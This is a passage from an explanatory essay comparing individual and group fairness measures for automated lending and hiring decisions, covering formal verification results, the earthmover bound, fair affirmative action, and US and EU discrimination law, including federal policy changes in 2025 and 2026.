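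Suppose, for example, that the lender estimates the chance of repayment as income divided by 100 and approves anyone with a chance of at least 0.50. An applicant with an income of 70 is approved with confidence 0.70, and one with an income of 20 is refused with confidence 0.80. The lender passes at ε = 5 and κ = 0.55, because confidence is above 0.55 only for incomes below 45 or above 55, and everyone within 5 of those applicants gets the same decision as they do. A chain of refusals that starts at 20 ends at 45, where confidence is no longer above 0.55 and the lender is no longer required to treat neighbouring applicants the same way.

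A steeper model passes only at a higher threshold. If the estimated chance rises from 0.01 at an income of 49 to 0.99 at 51, the lender fails at every κ below 0.99. The lowest threshold at which a model passes therefore measures how abruptly its estimates change near the boundary.

Athavale and colleagues trained networks of up to 50 neurons on German Credit, Adult, COMPAS and Law School, a set of records on US law students used to predict who will pass the bar exam. They checked the networks with Marabou, an existing verification tool. Their fairness results cover two of the networks:

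| Data set | Protected attribute | κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved fair | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved fair | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Violation found | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Violation found | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Violation found | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved fair | 171 minutes |

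The paper itself corrects the violation reported at 0.99. Marabou can't handle the curved softmax function, so the paper replaces it with an approximation made of straight segments. It reports no error from this step for networks with two outputs, but the COMPAS network has three, and its approximate confidence can be off by about 0.17. On the real network, the violating pair had a confidence of 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, and the range in between is undecided.

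The paper doesn't state the tolerance for these fairness tests, but the German Credit results suggest that it was zero. A separate test of global robustness, with tolerances from 0.001 to 1.0, found counterexamples for this network at thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75. With two outcomes, the larger probability is never below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 exempts only exact ties. If this network had been fair at 0.5 with one of those positive tolerances, it would also have been robust at that tolerance, and it was not. If the tolerance was zero, the table shows the results of attribute-swap tests.

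### Are the Adult and Law School networks nearly constant?

Athavale and colleagues report proofs of robustness for the Adult and Law School networks at confidence values above 0.5, each completed in 50 seconds or less. Because both networks have two outputs, the proofs exempt no inputs if they hold at a threshold of exactly 0.5, and the chain argument applies. No numeric attribute with a positive tolerance could then affect the outcome. That would be odd for the Law School network, which is supposed to use test scores and grades.

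The reported accuracies allow a rough check, because a network that gives everyone the same outcome is right as often as the more common class occurs.

The Adult network has an accuracy of 77%. According to *Reranking individuals* (2024), 23.93% of the people in Adult have a high income, so a network that always predicted a low income would be right 76.1% of the time. The counts in *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023), which cover 45,222 records, give 75.2%. The network is one or two percentage points better than a constant prediction, and that gain could come from categories such as occupation.

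The network's accuracy on Law School is 0.94, but whether that beats predicting a pass for everyone depends on the version of the data. *Predictors of Bar Passage* (Law School Admission Council, 1998) reports that 94.8% of the participants in its study eventually passed (21,886 of 23,086), so predicting a pass for everyone would be at least as accurate as the network. But *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) describes a version with 8.07 passes for every failure, or 89%, and 0.94 would be a real improvement on that. Athavale and colleagues describe their data as covering about 27,000 students, which matches neither version but is closer to the full study than to the smaller version's 20,798 records.

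Both networks are therefore probably close to constant, though the evidence is better for Adult than for Law School. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't report how often each network predicts each outcome. It is consistent with the paper's remark that larger networks were no more accurate. But "above 0.5" could mean that the lowest threshold tested was slightly higher than 0.5, in which case a network could still have a boundary with low confidence on both sides. The later paper by Athavale, Teuber and colleagues proves the small Law School network robust at a threshold of 0.6, with a tolerance of 0.1 on inputs scaled from −1 to 1, but a network with very flat probabilities could pass that test without being constant.

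A network that is barely more accurate than a constant answer isn't necessarily constant. In German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 loans are good, so the network's accuracy of 0.71 is also barely better than always answering "good". But the robustness test found genuine counterexamples, which a constant network can't have.

### Who loses protection

A confidence threshold exempts decisions near the boundary from the fairness requirement. A small difference between people can change these decisions, and that difference may be group membership.

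Suppose the biased lender that adds 3 to incomes in A estimates the chance of repayment by dividing the adjusted income by 100. It refuses applicants from B with incomes between 47 and 50, although it would approve them if they belonged to A. This is clearly discrimination, and the attribute-swap test detects it. But the lender's confidence never exceeds 0.53 in these cases, so at κ = 0.58 it passes the confidence-based test, even with a tolerance of 5. The threshold was meant to exempt the unavoidable jump at the cut-off, but it also exempts every case in which group membership decided the outcome.

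The main defence of the exception for uncertain cases is that they don't have to be decided automatically. Zhao and colleagues say that real systems often exclude low-confidence outputs from decisions, and Athavale, Teuber and colleagues suggest rejecting them or sending them to a person. The exception is easier to justify if the lender does this. If the lender instead refuses everyone below 0.50, nothing makes up for the lost protection. If a loan officer reviews the uncertain cases, those applicants depend on the officer's fairness, which a proof about the network doesn't cover.

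The chain argument also applies to manual review. Suppose the lender automatically decides cases with a confidence of at least 0.80 and refers the rest to a loan officer, which makes review a third outcome. Applicants who score 79 and 81 are similar, but one has to wait for review and the other gets the loan at once. The jump has moved from the cut-off to the edges of the review band, where it may do less harm.

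Athavale, Teuber and colleagues weaken the requirement further by counting a pair as a violation only if the network is confident about both inputs. In their example, a network labels a picture a dog with 95% confidence, then labels it a cat with 60% confidence after a few pixels change. At a threshold of 0.80, this is a violation under the original definition but not under the new one. They argue that no one would act on the 60% label anyway. For a loan, that is true only if the lender has a rule against acting on such low-confidence decisions. For the lender that ignores group, the new definition lowers the lowest passing threshold at ε = 5 from 0.55 to 0.525.

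A high enough confidence threshold can also make the requirement empty. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence everywhere passes without being tested, but reply that an accurate network with low confidence is badly calibrated and so undesirable. Their reply doesn't cover predictions that are uncertain by nature, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The COMPAS network is right 74% of the time, so if it were well calibrated, its average confidence would also be about 74%. A proof of fairness that covers only predictions with confidence above 99.9% might then apply to hardly anyone.

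## What each kind of test detects and misses

A lender can fail a test of ε-fairness and a test of demographic parity for unrelated reasons, because the two kinds of test differ in several respects:

| | ε-fairness | Group criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of comparison | Two people | Two groups |
| What counts as a failure | One violating pair anywhere in the input domain | A gap between averages |
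| What the auditor needs | The model, the tolerances and the input domain | Decisions about a population, with group labels and sometimes true outcomes |
| Same model, new applicants | Same result | Possibly a different result |
| Effect of a larger tolerance | Harder to pass | Easier to pass |

Suppose a fault in the lender's model makes it refuse anyone from B with an income of exactly 62. If one such person applies, the approval rate in B falls from 30% to 29%, which no one would notice. But this fault alone makes the model fail the attribute-swap test. A lender that refuses everyone from B also fails, so a pass or fail result is little help in judging how much discrimination there is.

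Group results also depend on who applies. The lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from A and 30 of 100 from B. Suppose its staff persuade 50 of the 70 people it would have refused from B not to apply. It then approves 30 of the remaining 50 from B, which is also 60%, and achieves parity without changing its rule. The pairwise result stays the same, but it doesn't reveal the discouragement either.

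An auditor without data on real applicants must assume a population, and that assumption can determine the result. Sun and colleagues' tool for verifying parity draws inputs uniformly at random unless the user supplies the actual distribution. If incomes in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the lender approves half of each group and the 30-point gap disappears. When group membership is independent of every other input in the sample, only a model that uses group membership directly can show a gap.

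### A permitted gap between rates

The tolerance in a group test applies only to rates, so even a 5-point tolerance allows open discrimination. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants in each group are equally well qualified. The lender could approve all 60 in A, reject five of the 60 in B purely because of their group, and stay within the tolerance.

Auditors usually have only a sample of decisions, so they must also account for sampling error when judging whether a gap exceeds its tolerance. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) developed a test that certifies a violation only when the data show with high confidence that the gap is larger than the tolerance. They applied it to 2,174 black and white defendants with COMPAS scores of at least 5 out of 10, which they treated as predictions of reoffending. The reoffending rate was higher for black defendants than for white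 defendants, by at least 2.51 percentage points at 90% confidence. This is a violation if the tolerance is 1 point. If the tolerance is 3 points, the test does not certify a violation, although the true gap could still be larger than 3.

The figure of 2.51 is probably somewhat too high. The method assumes negligible error in the reference rate, here the white defendants' reoffending rate, but Tang and colleagues estimated that rate from the same limited sample. They mention an earlier audit, which repeatedly resampled the data and certified a gap of only 1.87 points.

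A test that rarely raises false alarms also misses many real violations. In one simulation, Tang and colleagues divided 1,000 people into 26 groups and made half of them exceed the tolerance. The certification test found 19% of the violating groups, and on average 4% of its flags were false. A more sensitive version, which they recommend for early warnings, found 58% of them, and 16% of its flags were false. An exhaustive check for violating pairs has no sampling error of this kind, because it covers every input in the domain.

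### Four rules for the same applicants

Neither the attribute-swap test nor demographic parity implies the other, as four rules for the lender's 200 applicants show:

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Swap test | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 50 for everyone | 60 | 30 | Pass | Fail |
| Cut-offs of 57 for A and 43 for B | 45 | 45 | Fail | Pass |
| Cut-off of 50 for A, lottery for B | 60 | 60 | Fail | Pass |
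| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | Pass | Pass |

The separate cut-offs are 57 for A and 43 for B, on the assumption that 45 people in each group earn at least that much. An applicant with an income of 50, or any income from 43 to just under 57, would then get a loan in B but not in A. At least 15 of the 45 loans in B would also go bad, since only 30 people there would repay.

In the lottery, the lender draws 60 names from the 100 applicants in B without looking at their incomes, so two people from B with identical incomes can get different answers. Although the approval rates in A and B are equal, an applicant with an income of 62 is certain of a loan in A but has only a 60% chance in B.

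A rule that refuses everyone is ε-fair at every tolerance, and it meets equalised odds because the true and false positive rates are 0 in both groups. Yet 90 people who would have repaid get no loan, and the lender does no business. Both tests compare how people fare relative to each other, so they can't detect a rule that treats everyone equally badly.

### Three cases against parity

Dwork and colleagues back up their objection to parity with three examples.

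"Fairness Through Awareness" calls the first "reduced utility". Suppose the most talented students in a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the majority the reverse is true. An employer that doesn't know this looks for talent among people with a background in economics. It hires equal shares of both groups but gets the strongest candidates from the majority and the weaker ones from the minority.

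This employer also passes the attribute-swap test because it considers only the field of study. Its mistake is ignoring group membership. A gifted engineer from the minority is the counterpart of a gifted finance student from the majority, and a similarity metric can place them close together. ε-fairness can't represent this similarity because it compares two people's fields of study the same way regardless of their groups.

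In a "self-fulfilling prophecy", a company picks unqualified members of a group so that their poor results will justify excluding the group later. Dwork and colleagues mention a milder version in hiring, where firms under audit invite enough minority candidates to interview but take less care to invite the best ones. This carelessness can have the same effect. In the lender's lottery, about 42 of the 60 borrowers from B would default, compared with 6 of the 60 from A, and a later manager could cite those figures as a reason to stop lending to B.

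"Subset targeting" exploits the freedom to choose which members of each group to include. For example, an advertiser can show an ad to the same share of both groups, but select people from one group who are likely to want the product and people from the other who almost certainly don't. Nearly all the customers then come from the first group.

The attribute-swap test detects the last two practices if a model carries them out. The company accepts a weak candidate from one group but would refuse the same candidate if they belonged to the other, and the advertiser shows the ad to interested people only if they belong to the favoured group.

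### Discrimination that cancels out

Parity can hold even if group membership affects every decision. Suppose groups A and B each consist of 50 teachers and 50 plumbers, and the lender approves only the teachers from A and only the plumbers from B. Both approval rates are 50%, but each of the 200 applicants would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group.

The same thing can happen when two protected attributes interact. Suppose a lender approves only men from A and women from B. If A and B have equally many applicants and half of each group are women, the approval rate is 50% for men, for women, for A and for B. Parity by sex and parity by group both hold, so neither test detects that no woman from A ever gets a loan.

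Dwork and colleagues give an example in which parity between groups hides discrimination against a subgroup. An advertiser wants to avoid people with AIDS, and an advertising network enforces parity between people with and without HIV. Suppose one in ten people with HIV has AIDS. The network could put everyone with AIDS into one market segment, together with a tenth of the people who don't have HIV. The segment then contains 10% of each group, so parity holds. By refusing to deal with that segment, the advertiser excludes everyone with AIDS and loses only a tenth of its customers without HIV.

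An auditor can look for such cases by comparing smaller groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain hardly anyone. Tang and colleagues had this problem when they divided the women in the COMPAS data by race and age. They left out six combinations with fewer than eight people, and only 27 of the women with a high-risk score were white and over 45. They still found that white women under 25 with a high-risk score reoffended at a rate at least 15 points below the average for everyone with such a score. The overall gap between black and white defendants was much smaller, and an auditor who compared only those two groups would miss this difference.

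Pairwise tests work even for combinations of attributes that few people have, because an auditor can make up the applicants. But a pairwise test would not have found the problem with young white women, because that finding depends on who reoffended.

### A uniform rule that excludes one group

Most seriously, pairwise tests miss rules that apply equally to everyone but still shut out most of one group. The classic case is redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods, usually because the residents are poor or not white.

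Suppose 80 of the 100 applicants from B live in one district, as do 10 of the 100 from A. The lender refuses everyone who lives there and approves everyone else, so it approves 90% of applicants from A and 20% from B. It passes the attribute-swap test because changing an applicant's group doesn't change their address. If two people must live in the same district to count as similar, the lender is also ε-fair at every income tolerance, because its decisions depend only on district. By this standard, the redlining lender does better than the lender with a single income cut-off, which fails at every positive tolerance.

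A parity test detects the 70-point gap, and would detect it just as easily if the lender had used shopping habits or first names instead of addresses, because the test doesn't require knowing which attribute acts as the proxy. Dwork and colleagues consider this an advantage of parity. When parity holds exactly, knowing a person's outcome doesn't help anyone guess the person's group.

The Lipschitz condition in "Fairness Through Awareness" can rule out redlining if the metric treats people from different districts as similar. But it gives little protection when most of a minority differs greatly from most of the majority in a way the metric counts as relevant. In the paper's example, the minority makes up 10% of the population, and nine tenths of it falls into a low-credit segment together with an equal number of people from the majority. A lender may show this segment a less attractive loan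 offer, but a hostile lender could instead show it an insulting message meant to drive people away. The lender would then lose nine tenths of its potential minority customers but only one tenth of those in the majority. The condition would still hold, because everyone in the segment sees the same message.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs, which excluded black workers far more often than white ones. It could not show that these requirements were related to job performance.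 Everyone faced the same requirements, so an attribute-swap test would not have detected the problem.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, include a rule of thumb for hiring called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender's rates of 30% and 60% would fail, since 30 is half of 60. The rule sets a group tolerance as a ratio, so it can disagree with a tolerance in percentage points. For example, rates of 60% and 50% pass with a gap of 10 points, while rates of 5% and 3% fail with a gap of 2 points.

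EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably, because of racial or ethnic origin, than someone else in a comparable situation. The other person can be hypothetical, as in an attribute-swap test. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive sets no numerical threshold for that disadvantage.

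### US federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. Several agencies have since changed their rules.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made the change that most directly affects lending. Its Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included an "effects test" since 1977 that allowed disparate-impact claims. The bureau proposed removing the test in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments and adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026. The final rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), argues that the act's text has no language about effects, unlike other statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed such claims. The Court has never decided whether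 the act allows them. The rule also acknowledges a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices as well as its motives.

The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the bureau's new reading of the act contradicts 50 years of consistent practice by Congress, courts and regulators. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives the rule's effective date as July 21, 2026, and considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

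Other agencies followed. In June, the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding the disparate-impact part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July, the Education Department did the same for its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Ma (2026) explains in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* that the standard had mattered most for school discipline, because schools suspend and expel black students more often. In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect force companies to take race into account, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

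The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has moved in the same direction on employment. On October 28, 2026, it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records. Refusing to hire people with a criminal record is a standard example of a neutral rule with unequal effects, because conviction rates differ by race. The commission has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule.

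Agencies can't repeal statutes, so the consequences vary by field. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it for housing in 2015, so workers and tenants can still sue on that basis. Students have less legal recourse because the Court held in 2001 that individuals can't sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which left enforcement to the federal government.

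Some of the data needed for group comparisons may disappear too. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes a second rule, from May 2026, that drops loan prices, reasons for denial and detailed race and ethnicity categories from the data lenders must report on small-business credit. In July, the EEOC voted to end the EEO-1 report, in which large employers count workers by race, sex and type of job. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urged readers to oppose the plan before public comments closed in August. Pairwise tests don't need these statistics, but they require access to the model, which outsiders rarely have.

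### Where the legal and formal concepts differ

Disparate treatment overlaps with failing the attribute-swap test, and disparate impact overlaps with failing parity, but each legal concept differs from its test in ways that could change the outcome of a case. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) warn in *This Thing Called Fairness* that lawyers and computer scientists often use the same words for different concepts, and they attribute part of the dispute over COMPAS to this.

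Disparate treatment depends on why someone made a decision. A lender who refuses a district because of its residents' race commits disparate treatment, even though the rule passes the swap test. If the lender had some other reason, the rule could be challenged only for its impact, and the CFPB no longer recognises that kind of claim for credit. Conversely, a trained model can fail the swap test even if no one intended it to.

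Disparate impact law, unlike demographic parity, lets the defendant justify a gap between groups and lets the plaintiff challenge that justification. The lender with a single cut-off could point out that 90% of its borrowers in each group repay. The applicants might then answer that another rule, perhaps one that also counts on-time rent payments, would predict repayment equally well and exclude fewer people from B.

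The most direct way to achieve parity may be illegal. Since 1991, US employment law has prohibited different cut-off scores on hiring tests for different races or sexes, so an employer could not copy the lender's cut-offs of 57 and 43. Credit law used to let lenders use race or sex to define who was eligible for special programmes aimed at people who would otherwise probably not get a loan. The CFPB's April 2026 rule ended that exception for race, colour, national origin and sex. This conflict gives some support to the Federal Trade Commission's argument that disparate-impact liability pushes companies towards decisions based on race. But a company can also narrow a gap by changing the criteria for everyone, without treating anyone differently because of race.

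The tolerance in ε-fairness has no close legal equivalent. Courts do compare people who are similar but not identical, usually as evidence of a hidden motive. In the violating pair with incomes of 48 and 52, the refused applicant from A could point to the approved one from B. The lender would reply that its cut-off is 50 for everyone. If that is true, the comparison no longer suggests discrimination, but the pair still violates ε-fairness.

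## When the two kinds of fairness agree and when they conflict

The redlining lender is ε-fair, yet it approves 90% of applicants from A and 20% from B. The largest possible gap in approval rates depends on how many people in each group have a similar counterpart in the other.

### Pairing people across groups

Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and we can match 80 from A with 80 from B so that the two people in each pair are within the tolerance. An ε-fair classifier gives both members of a pair the same outcome, so among these 80 it approves equally many from each group. Only the 20 left over in each group can produce a gap. At worst, the classifier approves all 20 in A and none in B, and the approval rates differ by 20 points. If m is the share of each group that we can pair in this way, then

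|approval rate in A − approval rate in B| ≤ 1 − m

When m is 1, ε-fairness guarantees demographic parity. Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, give an example of this kind in which six people apply for a loan, three with a protected attribute and three without. In each group, two of the three have the one qualification that should decide who is approved. Everyone has a counterpart in the other group, and approving the four qualified people satisfies both kinds of fairness. Mendez and Kampik call the two notions complementary, and *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), which develops the same framework, keeps that view.

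The redlining lender is at the other end. Ten people from A and 80 from B live in the district it refuses, which gives ten pairs. Outside the district there are 90 from A and 20 from B, which gives 20 more. So m is at most 0.3, and the gap can be as large as 70 points. That is exactly the gap this lender has. (Two people in the same district don't even have to be within the income tolerance, because a chain of similar people connects them.)

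We can also use the bound to infer from the gap how many people could be matched. The lender with a single cut-off of 50 passes the attribute-swap test and has a gap of 30 points, so we know without seeing any incomes that at most 70 people in each group have a counterpart with exactly the same income. If a classifier is only approximately fair, each matched pair that violates the fairness condition raises the maximum possible gap by one applicant. With 80 pairs and five violations, the limit is 25 points instead of 20.

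### The earthmover distance

The pairing bound treats two people as either similar or not. Dwork and colleagues proved a more general theorem for the Lipschitz condition, which uses degrees of similarity.

It uses the earthmover distance. We can picture each group as a heap of earth spread along the income scale, with more earth where there are more people. Both heaps contain the same total amount of earth, and earth can be divided into any fractions, so the groups don't need to be the same size. The work of moving some earth is the amount moved times the distance it travels, and the earthmover distance is the least total work needed to reshape one heap into the other.

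By the theorem, the approval rates of two groups under the Lipschitz condition can differ by at most the earthmover distance between the groups. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some rule that satisfies the condition produces a gap of exactly that size.

The first half follows from pairing people up. Each plan for moving the earth matches people in one group with people in the other, and the chances of approval within a pair differ by no more than the distance between the two people. The gap between the groups is therefore no more than the average distance over all pairs, and the plan with the smallest average gives the tightest limit. If we set the distance to 0 for pairs within the tolerance and 1 for all others, the smallest average is 1 − m, which gives the pairing bound again.

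Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 10 to 100 in group A and from 0 to 90 in group B. Let the distance between two people be the difference in their incomes divided by 100. We can match everyone in B with the person in A who earns 10 more, at a distance of 0.1. No other way of matching the groups gives a smaller average distance, because their average incomes differ by 10. The approval rates can then differ by at most 10 percentage points. A lender reaches that limit by making each applicant's chance of approval equal to their income divided by 100, which gives average chances of 55% in A and 45% in B.

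The condition that distances be at most 1 matters for the regulator from earlier, who divides the difference in income by 20. The same matching now has an average distance of 0.5, which limits the gap only to 50 points. But two people's chances of approval can't differ by more than 1, so any distance above 1 can be treated as 1. This allows a matching with a smaller average distance. Everyone whose income falls in the range the groups share is matched with someone of the same income, and the lowest ninth of B, with incomes below 10, is matched with the highest earners in A, at a distance of 1 each. The average distance is one ninth, so the largest possible gap is about 11 points. The lottery with chances rising from 0 at an income of 40 to 1 at 60 produces this gap, approving about 56% of A and 44% of B.

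So a small earthmover distance between the groups guarantees near-parity, while a large one permits a gap but doesn't require one. Even when the groups' attributes are distributed very differently, a lender who refuses everyone satisfies both kinds of fairness, so Wu and colleagues aren't quite right that the two can't hold together in that case. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* lists well-separated groups among the cases in which individual fairness can bring about group fairness. The theorem suggests the opposite, because the Lipschitz condition limits the gap less as the groups get further apart.

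### Imposing parity on groups that are far apart

Dwork and colleagues work out what happens when a lender has to satisfy both requirements anyway. In their example of loan offers, nine tenths of the minority but only one tenth of the majority belong to the low-credit segment. The metric places people within a segment very close together and people in different segments far apart, and the lender wants to show the good offer only to the high-credit segment.

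Let p be the chance of seeing the good offer in the low-credit segment and q the chance in the high-credit segment. Because people within a segment are so similar, everyone in it must have nearly the same chance, whatever their group. The share of the minority that sees the good offer is 0.9p + 0.1q, and the share of the majority is 0.1p + 0.9q. The two shares are equal only if p = q.

The lender can show the good offer to everyone, to no one, or by a lottery with equal odds, but it can't take credit into account. Relaxing parity a little doesn't help much, because if the two shares may differ by five points, p and q may differ by only about six.

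A related difficulty appears in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), which studies decisions about people who change their attributes to get a better result. It uses randomised classifiers to achieve individual fairness and then adds parity between groups. The parity requirement can leave no solution, so the paper relaxes it.

The lender can instead stop requiring that similar applicants in different groups be treated similarly. The lender with cut-offs of 57 for A and 43 for B did this, achieving equal approval rates by treating applicants with the same income differently. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* gives a short argument that any parity repair of a finished model has this effect. If the original scores differ between groups, the adjustment has to depend on group membership, so two people with identical attributes and scores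 but different groups get different results. The argument assumes that the repair changes the scores as little as possible, because giving everyone the same score would also achieve parity without using group membership.

### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise called "fair affirmative action". It requires parity between the groups and the Lipschitz condition within each group, and relaxes the condition across groups only as far as necessary.

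The method first assigns each member of the minority a set of counterparts in the majority, with a probability for each. The assignment must spread the minority as a whole evenly over the majority and give similar members of the minority similar sets of counterparts. Among the assignments that do this, the method picks the one with the smallest total distance between people and their counterparts. In the second step, the lender finds the best rule for the majority alone, subject to the Lipschitz condition, but also counts the losses it expects from the minority members assigned to each person. Each member of the minority then gets the treatment of a counterpart drawn at random with the assigned probabilities.

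In the example with two segments, 90% of the majority has high credit, so 90% of the minority must get high-credit counterparts. The 10% of the minority with high credit all get one. Each of the others gets a high-credit counterpart with probability 8/9 and a low-credit one with probability 1/9. If the lender's rule for the majority is to show the good offer only to the high-credit segment, then 90% of each group sees it, and parity holds. Every low-credit member of the minority has the same 8/9 chance of seeing the offer.

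This disadvantages the low-credit members of the majority, who never see the good offer, while equally creditworthy members of the minority nearly always do. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average size of such violations is no more than the average distance between minority members and their counterparts. If the two segments are at distance 1, both averages are 0.8 here, because 80% of the minority gets a counterpart from the other segment. A lender would have to depart much less from the original condition if the groups were nearly alike.

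The method makes it harder for a lender to deliberately pick the wrong members of the minority, because it keeps people as close as possible to their counterparts. But such a rule fails the attribute-swap test by design.

### Reaching parity with the smallest change

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, ask whether the most accurate way of achieving parity can also be individually fair. They leave out useless solutions, such as giving everyone the same score. They start with scores from a trained model and adjust them so that their distribution is the same in every group, keeping the squared change as small as possible.

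The best repair matches people by rank within their groups. If groups A and B are the same size, it gives the person at the 70th percentile of A and the person at the 70th percentile of B the average of their two scores, and does the same at every other percentile. Xu and Strohmer describe this as a different idea of similarity, in which two people are alike if they have the same rank within their own groups.

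Suppose each applicant's score is their income, and the distribution of incomes in B is again that of A shifted down by 10. The repair then lowers every score in A by 5 and raises every score in B by 5. If an applicant from A and an applicant from B both earn 50, the first ends up with a score of 45 and the second with 55.

That violates the Lipschitz condition whatever limit we set, because two people at distance 0 must get the same treatment. Xu and Strohmer prove that this happens whenever the original scores don't already satisfy parity, provided the repair has to work for every score in every group. Moving the scores only halfway to parity also fails, because the two applicants still get 47.5 and 52.5. Adding the same random noise to everyone's score doesn't remove the difference either.

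Individual fairness with two thresholds is less strict. It requires scores within ε of each other before the repair to be within δ of each other afterwards, so it leaves some room to treat people with equal scores differently. Xu and Strohmer show that the best repair meets this requirement if it moves no score by more than (δ − ε)/2. In the example every score moves by 5, so δ = ε + 10 is enough. With ε = 5 and δ = 11, the limit is 3, so only 60% of the repair is guaranteed to meet the requirement. The lender could lower the scores in A by 3 and raise those in B by 3, which would leave an average difference of 4 between the groups.

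This result concerns scores. If the lender applies a cut-off score of 50 after the full repair, it refuses the applicant from A who earns 50 and approves the applicant from B who earns the same.

Xu and Strohmer also applied their method to the predicted grades of 20,454 law students, divided into white and non-white. With a linear model, they estimated that the largest change to any prediction was 0.959. To guarantee individual fairness under full parity, δ would have to exceed ε by about 1.9. If the grades are on the usual four-point scale, that is nearly half the scale, so the guarantee is very weak. It is also based on the worst case, and most predictions change far less. Xu and Strohmer calculated how much of the repair the theorem covers, but did not count how many similar students would get different predictions.

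### Measured trade-offs

Experiments that measure both kinds of fairness in the same model broadly fit the theory. Wu and colleagues describe, without giving figures, one by Zhou, who altered the Adult data to bring the groups closer to parity and then checked how consistently the model treated similar people. Individual fairness fell more when the groups' attributes were further apart in earthmover distance. It was also more likely to fall when the groups differed in their averages than in their spread.

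In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) instead tried to make a model more consistent by smoothing each person's data towards that of their nearest neighbours. They ran 100 simulations with 5,000 people each, in which a hidden trait that influenced the outcome was one standard deviation higher on average in the privileged group. They measured inconsistency as the average difference between the prediction for a person and the mean prediction for the five people most similar to them.

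Compared with ordinary logistic regression, smoothing over nearest neighbours reduced the median inconsistency, which was already low, by 33%. The parity gap stayed about the same. A variant that was designed to produce parity, and in theory should have, had the largest gap. All the methods reduced accuracy, from about 3% for the mildest to 13% for the one designed to produce parity.

These simulations show that consistency can improve a good deal while parity stays where it was, not that the two work against each other. We should expect this if the groups differ on average and smoothing only compares neighbours. The inconsistency measure is also far more lenient than ε-fairness. It averages over five neighbours and then over everyone, so a few people treated very differently from their closest counterparts hardly affect it.

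*Stairway to Fairness* (2025) compares the two kinds of fairness in recommendations, including job recommendations by a language model. It uses "individual fairness" to mean that all users get recommendations of similar quality, whether or not the users themselves are similar. On every measure and data set, individual fairness was worse than group fairness, and differences within groups were larger than differences between them. This is partly because averaging over a group removes the variation within it. The result is a good reason not to rely on group averages alone, but it is weak evidence about whether similar users are treated similarly.

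### Is there a conflict of principle?

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) argues in four steps that the conflict comes from applying the measures bluntly, not from opposing principles.

People usually associate individual fairness with consistency, the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Binns points out that this principle doesn't specify which features make two cases alike. Two applicants from different groups count as similar only if we ignore their group, and consistency alone can't justify ignoring it.

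Binns also considers egalitarianism, which people usually associate with group fairness. In the version he discusses most, people shouldn't be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose. A similarity metric can also take such circumstances into account. If two students have the same exam score and one took the exam in a second language, the metric can treat that student as better qualified.

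The third step deals with the idea that everyone deserves to be judged as an individual. Binns thinks this idea counts against both kinds of fairness, even though it seems to favour individual fairness. A model that meets an individual fairness criterion still gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. It generalises from earlier people with those features and uses nothing about the person that isn't in the data.

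If no principle belongs to only one kind of measure, the choice has to depend on something else. For Binns it depends on what decision-makers believe about the cause of the differences between groups, and each belief has a measure of both kinds to go with it:

| Assumed cause of the differences | Individual measure | Group measure |
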